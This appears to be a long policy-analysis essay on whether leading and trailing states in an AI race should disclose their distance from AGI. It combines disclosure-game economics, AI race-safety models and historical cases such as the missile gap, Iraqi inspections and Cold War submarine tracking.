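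Suppose the two states are dividing a stream worth 10. A conflict now would be worth 6 to the monitoring state and 2 to its rival, so S is 10 − 6 − 2 = 2. A conflict after the rival had armed would be worth 7 to the rival, so G is 7 − 2 = 5. Let δ be 0.9 and c be 0.1. Monitoring then has to detect arming about 31% of the time if arming has a 20% chance of success in each period, and about 91% of the time if that chance is 40%.

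Faster arming also makes the security requirement harder to meet. If arming has a 20% chance of success, inspections can raise how much a conflict is worth to the monitoring state from 6 to about 7.1 before the deal breaks down. If the chance is 40%, the limit is about 6.1, because a state that can arm quickly gains more by expelling the inspectors. If AI progress is fast, the trailing state can therefore safely reveal less, even though the leading state needs to see more.

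According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring has to be more intrusive when a capability is small or resembles civilian technology, and is more dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place. Both problems apply to AI. A company's best evidence of its distance from AGI is probably kept near its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and its unpublished research. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer difficulties when a state has a free press and the relevant sites belong to civilian firms with no security role. This should make disclosure easier for the United States than for China, although private companies do much of the work in both.

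Britain had reason to hide its military weakness between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers would notice a battleship under construction. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, since a country could quickly call up conscripts or switch aircraft factories to military production. France insisted on inspections so that it could monitor Germany, but Britain resisted them. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown France how poorly prepared Britain was to keep that promise. A state that trails in AI may have similar worries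 about allies that depend on its technology.

Iraq had more to lose from inspections. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

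Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, since Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and Washington had other reasons to be hostile. But the case shows how a weak state's secrecy can convince a rival that the state is strong. Iraq suffered much more for its secrecy than Khrushchev did for his boasts.

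Verification can sometimes be reconciled with secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, then realized that it couldn't accept them at its own. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles. One device showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. To use this approach, a trailing state would need a test that showed how far it was from AGI without revealing why.

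### A laggard that is catching up

A trailing state can still be the rising power. If China is behind the United States but closing the gap, the United States, which is also the stronger military power, has the motive for preventive attack that Fearon describes. China would then have reason to hide its progress rather than its weakness.

In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, former White House national security official Jacob Stokes recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. He cites an estimate that American models are months ahead, but thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough is possible, perhaps from robotics. At an online event a week later, Stokes said the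 Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

Those measures include military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished, as 中华网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) reported. Stokes also discusses less drastic options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage about a "laggard state", here the United States after a Chinese breakthrough, that might sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He accepts that strikes could lead to full-scale war, according to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight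 in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what they might be used for.

The proposal gives China a reason to be careful about what it reveals, even though an exercise is not a plan to attack and might well show that intervention would be a mistake. American officials would be looking for intelligence that China was close to AGI, and a truthful Chinese disclosure could provide it. Data centres are also plausible targets, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

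Chinese commentators reacted angrily. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, wrote in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026) that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wanted China to hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, and then targets in the United States, using ICBMs with conventional warheads. He also called for China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped it would pass that number sooner than the Pentagon's forecast of 2030. Hu was writing as a retired journalist, and he stressed that officials on both sides avoid such talk in public. He said he wanted to deter the Americans from starting a war.

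Others denied that AGI could justify an attack. The commentary on 中华网 conceded that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that competition over technology is no reason for war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, argued in 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) that AGI, like the internet, is a foundation for other technologies, not a weapon like a nuclear bomb. He saw the proposal as a sign of American impatience.

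Hu's approach would let China deter an open attack without revealing anything about its AI, though it would do less to deter covert sabotage. Peng's argument would reassure Washington only if American officials agreed that a rival's AGI was no more threatening than its internet companies. But the CNAS report lists new military capabilities among the ways AGI could change the balance of power.

### Reasons to be open

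A trailing state has the most reason to disclose when the leader overestimates it. Iraq would have been safer if Washington had known the truth about its weapons, and the Soviet Union might have faced a smaller American build-up if Khrushchev had let the Americans count his missiles in 1958. In the bargaining example above, silence was worth 10 to a weak state, so disclosure is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 10 worth of sabotage, sanctions or extra competition. This is more likely when the leader is already frightened. If the leader isn't worried, the trailing state loses its leverage and prevents little harm by disclosing.

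If AGI is not Beijing's main aim, as CNAS suggests, China might reassure American officials more with evidence of where its money and computing power are going than with an estimate of how far it is from AGI. That evidence could also reveal less about its technical weaknesses.

A laggard might also disclose to slow the race. If uncertainty about the laggard's stamina helps keep the leader racing, as in Kydd's model, admitting that it can't keep up might persuade the leader to spend less and take more care. The missile gap gives this idea only limited support. American officials knew by September 1961 that they were well ahead, but Congress had already paid for many of the missiles, the services had plans for more, and the arsenal kept growing for years. Soviet disclosure in 1958 would have had a better chance of slowing the buildup. A laggard in AI that wants to slow its rival should probably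 disclose before the rival commits to the next generation of data centres, though companies with commercial reasons to build them may do so anyway.

Finally, a trailing state can ask for something in return for disclosing how far behind it is. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state rewards its rival with better terms for complying with the deal, and a state trailing in AI might similarly seek access to technology. It would have to negotiate before revealing everything, since the leader has less reason to trade for information it already has.

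## Who discloses first when strength can be proved and weakness cannot

Economists have studied a simpler version of the disclosure problem since the early 1980s. A seller knows how good a product is, and a buyer doesn't. The seller can prove the truth or say nothing, but can't fake evidence. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that saying nothing may not protect the seller for long.

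### How silence unravels

Suppose a used machine is equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 100, and buyers pay whatever they expect it to be worth. If no owner offers proof, every machine sells for 50. The owner of a machine worth 100 would get more by proving its value. Once those owners do, buyers know that any other machine is worth 0 or 50, and they will pay only 25 for it. Now the owner of a machine worth 50 wants to prove its value too. Only the worthless machines are left without proof, and buyers pay nothing for them. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so one type of owner after another discloses.

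If governments were in the same position as these owners, they would reveal their distance from AGI without a treaty. But unravelling often stops partway, and one reason is that proof can be expensive. If proof costs 30, the owner of the best machine still buys it and keeps 70. The owner of a machine worth 50 would keep only 20, less than the 25 that buyers pay for a machine without proof, so that owner stays silent and the worthless machines sell for 25 as well. For a state, the drawbacks of proof include whatever else the rival learns from the evidence.

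*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds, however, that unravelling can survive disclosure costs when very bad outcomes are common enough. If the worst machine leaked poison and would cost its buyer 100 to clean up, nobody would take an unproven machine at any price, and the owner of a machine worth 50 would spend 30 to prove it. A state might likewise accept the losses from disclosure if its rival could otherwise mistake it for a target worth bombing.

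Unravelling can also fail when the buyer has few possible responses. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, describe a buyer who can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she buys the add-on only if she expects quality of at least ¾. Suppose the seller makes money only when she buys the add-on. Every seller with quality above ½ can then prove only that. The average quality in this group is ¾, so she buys the add-on from all of them, and the best sellers would gain nothing by proving more. (Full disclosure is also possible in this model, but the sellers are not forced into it.) A government deciding whether to attack also has few possible responses. If it attacks whenever it thinks its rival is probably close to AGI, evidence that moves its estimate from 60% to 90% does not change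 its decision.

A third obstacle is doubt about whether the seller has any evidence. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this idea to work by Dye in 1985 and by Jung and Kwon in 1988. Suppose half of all owners have no way to prove what their machine is worth. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent owner lacks proof or is hiding a low value. They will pay 37.5 for a machine without proof, so an owner who knows that a machine is worthless can collect that price by keeping quiet. A government that has never estimated its distance from AGI is like an owner without proof, and China's may be one. Because such governments may exist, a government that has made an estimate and doesn't like the answer can hide it by staying silent.

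### Two bad ends and one-sided evidence

A state near AGI may want to look weaker than it is, unlike a seller, who always wants to look better. The state would usually do best to look strong enough to keep its bargaining leverage but not so close to AGI that its rival feels it must attack. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders who never strictly gain from revealing exactly what they are, and finds that the possible outcomes range from full disclosure to complete silence. The weakest states and those closest to AGI fit that description, but a state in between would like its rival to know the truth.

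A state can prove that it has a capability by using it, but it can't easily prove that it has nothing better. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new hedge fund that shows investors its trading record. The investors don't know when the fund started trading, so the manager can leave out a bad early period. However long a record they see, the real one might be longer. A state hiding its best AI system would leave out its latest results instead of its earliest, but its rival would face the same doubt. AI companies already hold back models stronger than the ones they release, and engineers can make a capable system do badly on a test.

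Inspectors could in principle search a country's data centres for a better system, but the search might expose other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* also describes this danger. The proof that a weak state needs is therefore likely to be the kind that puts the most secrets at risk.

The unravelling would still happen with used machines if each owner could prove only that a machine was worth at least a certain amount, because no owner wants to understate its value. This limit on the evidence matters when someone wants to look weaker than they are. A state close to AGI can do that by showing less than it has, whereas a state far from AGI can't demonstrate a system it hasn't built. It can only make claims, and Khrushchev's claims about missiles worked only while the Americans couldn't count the missiles.

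### An illustration with three types

In an invented example, a state is near AGI, far from it or at a middle distance, and its rival thinks all three equally likely. If the rival learns the truth, a near state's payoff is −6, a middle state's is +3 and a far state's is −3. If the rival can only narrow the possibilities to a group, the state's payoff is the average for that group. A near state can show a near-level system, a middle-level one or nothing. A middle state can show a middle-level system or nothing, and a far state has nothing worth showing.

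This game has more than one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which no type can do better by changing only its own choice). In one equilibrium, near and middle states both show a middle-level system. The rival can't tell them apart, so each gets the average of −6 and +3, or −1.5. A far state's silence reveals that it is far, and it gets −3. A near state would do worse by showing everything, and a near or middle state that stayed silent would look far and get −3.

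In another equilibrium, all three types stay silent and each gets −2. A middle state would like to demonstrate its system, but the rival would assume that any state giving a demonstration was near AGI, so demonstrating would give the middle state −6.

| Type | Near and middle show a middle-level system | All stay silent | States can also prove weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | −1.5 | −2 | −6 |
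| Middle | −1.5 | −2 | +3 |
| Far | −3 | −2 | −3 |

The silent equilibrium depends on a rather odd belief, since a middle state has at least as much reason as a near one to show a middle-level system. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) proposes a test. An equilibrium fails if a group of types could announce a joint change of behaviour that only they are able and willing to make, and all of them would gain once the other side understood who was in the group. Here near and middle states could announce that they will both show a middle-level system. Each would improve from −2 to −1.5, and a far state couldn't join them. The silent equilibrium therefore fails the test, and the one with the modest demonstration passes.

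In practice, a government would have to persuade its rival that states at either distance had reason to give the same demonstration. An anxious intelligence service might reject this and keep assuming the worst, so the test doesn't rule out silence between governments.

If the modest demonstration does become normal, a leader close to AGI can conceal its strength by giving one too, and a laggard may expose itself by having nothing to show. Modest behaviour is then poor evidence of modest strength. This hurts the middle state, which would get +3 if it could prove that it had nothing better. Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness*, finds a different reason for a strong state to act weak while bargaining, which is that it will benefit if war comes and its opponent has underestimated it.

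None of these patterns makes the state safer on average. The three payoffs average −2 in every column of the table, so disclosure only moves harm from one type to another. This follows from the assumption that each group gets its average payoff. Real disclosures could reduce the average harm, for example by preventing an attack on a state that was never close to AGI.

### What the rival already believes

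The modest demonstration stops working if the rival is already frightened. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the state is near AGI, a 20% chance that it is at the middle level and a 20% chance that it is far away. Showing a middle-level system rules out the last possibility, so the rival's estimate that the state is near AGI rises to 75%. Near and middle states then get −3.75 on average, which is worse than the −3.6 that every type gets if all stay silent. With these payoffs, a modest demonstration helps only while the rival thinks a near state is less than twice as likely as a middle one.

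These averages may understate the danger from a rival that must choose between attacking and waiting. Suppose the rival initially puts a 40% chance on the state being near and 30% on each other type. The averages still favour a demonstration, but it raises the rival's belief that the state is near to 57%. Under the rule in the section on leading states, the rival attacks once that belief passes 50%, so the demonstration would provoke an attack that silence would have avoided.

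The result would change if inspectors could prove weakness by confirming that a state had nothing better than what it had shown. A middle state would then disclose to get +3. A silent state would have to be near or far, with an average of −4.5, so a far state would disclose to get −3. A near state would stay silent, and its rival would infer that it was near. Unravelling would work again, but it would start from the middle instead of the top. Inspectors wouldn't need an exact measurement, only proof of a maximum, because demonstrations already prove a minimum.

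A far state gains little from this. Its payoff is −3, the same as when near and middle states gave a modest demonstration, and lower than the −2 it got when everyone stayed silent. It clearly benefits only if the rival is badly frightened, as in the 60% example, where proof would improve its payoff from −3.6 to −3. Iraq in 2003 was in roughly this position. A state that is advanced but still well short of AGI gains the most, so it has the best reason to fund research into verification. A government's refusal to help would be hard to interpret, since near and far states could both have reasons to refuse.

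### Reasons to show strength

The example assumes that a state does worst when its rival knows it is near AGI. But leaders also gain from showing strength, and the result would reverse if that gain were large enough for a known near state to do better than a known middle state. If a near state got +2, it would still prefer to pass for a middle state, because the two together would average +2.5. If it got +5, it would prove how close it was, a middle state would then prove its own level, and disclosure would unravel from the top, as it does with used machines. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons will still protect the laggard after AGI. If so, this unraveling is more likely, because the laggard has less reason to attack.

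Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine when states reveal military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Unlike a new tank, which still works if the enemy knows about it, a method of jamming enemy missiles may stop working once the enemy finds the weakness it exploits. A state that hides such a capability gets no political benefit from it, and one that merely claims to have it may not be believed. Earlier scholars mostly concluded that states would keep these capabilities secret. Green and Long argue that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and the rival would struggle to counter it.

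The main case is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at this and kept it secret. Tracking gave warning of Soviet preparations for war that was hard to get any other way, and American officials thought the Soviet Union could easily counter it. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy then gave the secret away. The Soviet Union developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines closer to home, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it had lost.

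By the 1980s, American admirals were talking much more openly about tracking submarines, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quiet submarines, even if it knew a lot about how the Americans found them. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said a former American policymaker had told the researchers that the aim was to show Moscow a "mountain" of military and industrial strength too high to climb. Long thought this had been fairly effective.

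An earlier essay, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives shorter examples. According to East German intelligence sources, an American programme called CANOPY WING could interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. Washington kept it secret, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet military communications to show that Moscow was lying about the shootdown. The ability to intercept them was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul.

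The United States also showed that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently misleading the Soviet Union about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020) likewise recommends in *Article Review 145* revealing what a weapon can do and hiding the technical details. An AI developer could do this quite easily by letting foreign officials set tasks for a system without giving them its weights or training methods.

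Mahnken (2021), in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state can reveal more if it is ready to take the next step in the competition. An AI leader with a better system almost finished would lose less by showing its current one. He also writes that China hid new weapons for a long time to avoid provoking a concerted response, then began to parade them, including two new missiles in 2015 and several more in 2019. This resembles the behavior of a far state that stays silent until it has something worth demonstrating.

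Mahnken also suggests hinting at breakthroughs that may not exist, so that a rival wastes money responding to them. This might work against a rival that spends too much on defence, but it would be reckless against one deciding whether to attack before AGI arrives. Bluffing would also make later demonstrations less convincing, because the rival would have good reason to suspect a trick.

Timing affects what a leader gains from disclosure. In the podcast, Long says that revealing a secret capability during a crisis has limited value unless the state can lock in what it wins. Otherwise the rival can back down, fix its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, sees more uses for revealing a capability in a crisis: it can substitute for military action, reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and compensate for weakness on the battlefield.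 A state that uses its AI lead to win concessions should probably reveal that lead before a crisis begins and seek terms that will last even if the laggard catches up.

In *Correspondence*, an exchange that included Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss a further risk, that a capability may spread once a state reveals it. This matters more for AI than for submarine tracking, because all rival laboratories learn from a demonstration that a result is possible, and anyone with enough access to a model can train another on its answers. A leader trying to discourage a laggard might therefore show it how to catch up. Hiding the method, as the United States did with stealth, would reduce this risk but not remove it, because knowing that something can be done is valuable in itself.

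Much of an AI lead meets Green and Long's two conditions for safe disclosure. A rival that learns about a better model can't cancel it with a software patch, and the leader may have several ways to build the next one. But these conditions concern technical countermeasures, and an AI leader also has to worry about sabotage or an attack. The United States already had the capabilities it revealed in the 1980s, whereas a state that announces it is close to AGI doesn't have it yet, and its rival can still try to stop it.

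### Who moves first

When states can prove only strength, and the rival isn't badly frightened, a state with a modest system to show should disclose first. This will usually be the leader, whether it is close to AGI or a moderate distance away. If the rival already thinks the state is probably near AGI, the state does better to stay silent, unless it gains more from showing its strength than it risks from an attack. A trailing state that is far from AGI would like to correct that belief but cannot prove it is far away.

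If states can also prove weakness, the first to disclose should be a state at a middle distance from AGI, which could be a leader with years still to go or a laggard not far behind. A state far behind has reason to disclose earlier only if the other side badly overestimates its progress. A leader close to AGI would disclose last, if at all.

The leader and the laggard may also be the same type. This could happen if American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, as in the estimate Stokes cites. With that lead, if AGI is still years away, both states are at a middle distance from it and either could reasonably disclose first. If AGI is only a year away, both are near it, and each has reason to wait for the other.

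## How knowledge of the gap changes the race and its safety

A state that learns how close its rival is may also change how carefully it builds AI. A government that finds it is barely ahead may skip tests it would have run with a comfortable lead, and if its AI then gets out of control, both countries suffer. Disclosure can therefore make an accident more or less likely even if neither state would attack the other.

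### Three levels of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score always wins.

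The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1, no more than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The first case sounds odd, but they thought AI researchers were close to it at the time, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With two teams and an enmity of 0.9, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

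| Spread of capabilities (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Risk falls as µ rises, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners. Ignorance is safest in every row, but a government already knows about its own programme, so in practice it must choose between private and public information.

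When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Doubling µ cuts the chance that both are weak to about a quarter. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from two teams having similar capabilities, whether weak or strong, and doubling µ only halves the chance of that. Public information is therefore worse when µ is large. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can be safer when µ and enmity are both low. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private.

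### Close and distant rivals

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. They write enmity as η and give state i a probability of winning of

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where k is a state's performance, meaning its capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the state that performs better always wins, as in the older model.

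In that limit, if both states know each other's capabilities, their safety levels are

leader: min(1, Δ/η)

laggard: (1 − η) × min(1, Δ/η)

where Δ is the gap, measured here in capability rather than time. The laggard will cut safety until winning would be worth no more to it than losing. Losing is worth 1 − η times the leader's safety, so that is how low the laggard will go. To stay ahead, the leader can be more careful than the laggard only by the size of the gap. Together these two conditions give the formulas. If η is 0.9:

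| Gap (Δ) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

The last column depends only on the leader's safety, because in this limit the leader always wins.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2. If capabilities are private, it chooses a safety level of 0.63 whoever its rival is, which leaves a 37% chance of disaster. If both states then learn that the gap is 0.09, the risk rises to 90%. If they learn that it is 0.9, the laggard cannot win by cutting corners, so the leader can be completely careful and the risk disappears. At a gap of about 0.57, the risk is the same as when capabilities are private.

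The leader's caution here depends on what it knows about the laggard. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't analyse one-sided disclosure, but their model suggests that a leader won't become more careful just by announcing its own position, because it also needs to learn the laggard's. A distant laggard would want the leader to know its position, since its expected payoff is 0.1 when the gap is 0.9 and only 0.01 when the gap is 0.09.

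But a laggard that is closer would like to send the same message. Suppose its capability is 0.75 but it convinces the leader that it is only 0.3. The leader believes the gap is 0.9, chooses full safety and performs at 0.2. The laggard can now win with a safety level just under 0.55, for a payoff of about 0.55, compared with 0.05 if the leader knew the truth. A leader that understood this would ignore unverified claims of weakness, and weakness is hard to prove.

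Lower enmity also makes a given gap safer. If enmity (η) falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the leader's safety at a gap of 0.45 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In this model, enmity includes both how much a state dislikes its rival and how much it loses by coming second. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will still protect the loser, η may be lower than the usual talk of an AI race implies, which would make disclosure less dangerous.

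### How decisive the race is

With µ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above that. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so they soon stop. If capabilities are private, a weak state may keep taking risks because it doesn't know that its rival is too far ahead to catch. At very high m the difference shrinks again. A chart in Emery-Xu and colleagues' August 2023 manuscript marks the two cases as equal in the limit, which agrees with the 49% for both in the first table.

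The published article also gives a condition for public information to be riskier in a fully decisive race:

µ > ((η + 1)³ + η²) / 3η

If η is 0.9, µ would have to exceed about 2.84. This appears to be an error, because the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which should apply in this limit, put the crossover at about 1.44. At a µ of 2, they already make public information riskier (38% versus 30%). The cube should probably be a square, which would match those formulas whenever µ is at least 1 + η.

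Nobody can measure m for AI. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier draft of the same work, suggests m is high if developers can reach transformative AI by applying more computing power to known methods, because the state with more computing power can then expect to win. If developers still have to find the right algorithm among many possibilities, m is lower and a weaker state might find it first.

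Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a state to treat a race as decisive when it thinks progress will be fast and predictable. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. The Manhattan Project's costs reached 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, and the government went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. (The project's scientists had calculated that this was improbable.)

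On this account, states should be open early in a race and more guarded near the end. The risk of preventive attack also favors this timing for a leader. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. By September 2026, executives were announcing that AGI had arrived, so the early period when openness is safest may be nearly over. If a state made a surprise breakthrough by another route, as Stokes thinks China might in robotics, the race would have been less decisive than it looked.

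### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. They use the missile gap as the example of a large supposed gap with private information, because the United States raced when it wrongly thought it was behind.

The space race is an example of a small gap that became public. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and Eisenhower gave the American programme low priority. After Sputnik, the United States sped up its own programme. A launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. This fits the theory well, since a public demonstration by a slightly more advanced rival led the other state to hurry.

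Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but never finished developing them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that racing would have been futile because everyone could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were. Other explanations are possible, including the benefits of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the threat of retaliation. A large, known gap didn't stop North Korea, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to high enmity.

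Their example of a small private gap is weaker. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, but it was far behind the superpowers, and it isn't clear which close rival would have raced against it. The example does show that secrecy can keep a programme from alarming others, but it offers little evidence on whether the United States and China would be more careful if neither knew how close the other was.

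### Safety and preventive attack

In these models, states can't attack each other or decide what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat information as a fixed feature of the race and suggest studying voluntary disclosure and spying in later work. Their results therefore compare races with more and less information, but don't show which state would want to move from one to the other.

A large gap looks less safe if the rival might attack. A leader that is far ahead has time to be careful, but its rival may have more to fear from a long period in which only the leader has AGI. If the gap is small, the rival can expect to catch up soon, so it has less reason to attack and more reason to cut corners on safety. Disclosing a two-year gap might therefore prevent an accident but provoke sabotage, while disclosing a two-month gap might make sabotage less likely and an accident more likely. A leader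 deciding what to reveal has to consider the risk of sabotage as well as the risk of an accident.

In their basic model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's safety matters too, and both states become less careful because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. The extension seems closer to the case of AI, since a laggard won't switch off its systems when the leader reaches AGI. It also makes the laggard's very low safety levels in the second table more worrying.

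*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a different pattern when states choose whether to use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If they are bitter rivals and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard gambles on the unsafe technology, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a fully decisive race becomes more dangerous as the gap approaches zero. News that the laggard has caught up could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on whether it was gambling mainly to close the gap.

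### Laggards that give up

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that both states stay in the race. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) studies two competitors that can quit. They try to complete a two-stage project without knowing at the start whether the first stage is possible. The contest's organiser decides when to tell them about each other's progress.

Suppose a competitor working at full effort pays a cost c per unit of time, completes the first stage at rate λ if it is possible, and completes the second at rate ν. Once one competitor finishes the first stage and the other finds out, the leader continues if the final prize is at least c/ν. The laggard, which still has two stages to complete, continues only if the prize is at least

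(c/ν) × (1 + (2ν + r)/λ)

where r is the rate at which they discount the future. If c is 1, λ is 2, ν is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the leader needs a prize of 2 and the laggard needs 3.1. A prize of 2.5 would keep the leader working and make the laggard quit.

The same news also proves that the first stage is possible. Bimpikis and colleagues call this the encouragement effect, and it can keep a competitor from abandoning a project it was about to give up as hopeless. An AI laggard that sees the leader's new system learns both that it is behind and that the next step is possible. If the prize is large enough, only the second lesson affects whether it continues. A government that expects AGI to shift the balance of power probably values the prize far too highly to quit on learning that it is behind, so a leader shouldn't count on discouraging it.

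Openness about failure could slow a race more. Suppose two states think there is a 50% chance that an approach to AGI can work, and that if it can, each has a 50% chance of success within a year. A state that fails for a year without knowing how its rival has done lowers its estimate that the approach can work to 33%. If it learns that its rival failed too, the estimate falls to 20%. Bimpikis and colleagues treat this discouragement as a problem, because the contest organiser in their model wants the innovation. They find that the organiser often does better by waiting before announcing partial progress. Two governments that wanted a slower race might prefer to share their failures promptly, though each would have to believe that the other wasn't hiding a success.

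### Warnings from a state that is ahead

A leader may discover that its systems are dangerous before anyone else has systems capable enough to show the problem. If it warns its rival and asks for restraint, the rival has reason to be suspicious, because a pause would preserve the leader's advantage. AI companies already face a version of this difficulty. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and are urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

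*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines two AI laboratories that each have a private way of detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that selects evidence to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in everything the two share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

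Selective disclosure can make an alarming test result less convincing. Suppose a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if a system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe, and the rival initially considers the two equally likely. If the leader runs one test and reports an alarming result, the rival's estimate that the system is dangerous rises to 80%. If the rival thinks the leader ran five tests and would show only an alarming result, its estimate rises to just 60%, because five tests of a safe system would produce at least one alarming result about two-thirds of the time. The leader could avoid this problem by announcing its tests beforehand and publishing all the results.

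A leader's warning is hard to verify, since a laggard may be able to check it only when its own systems are nearly as advanced. By then the gap is small, and in a decisive race that is when both states have the strongest reason to cut safety. A leader far ahead could act on a warning without losing much of its lead but would have trouble convincing anyone else. It could let foreign experts examine its system, which would reveal its lead and perhaps some of its methods. It would reveal less by publishing the test itself, so that the laggard can run it on its own models as they improve and rely on its own results.

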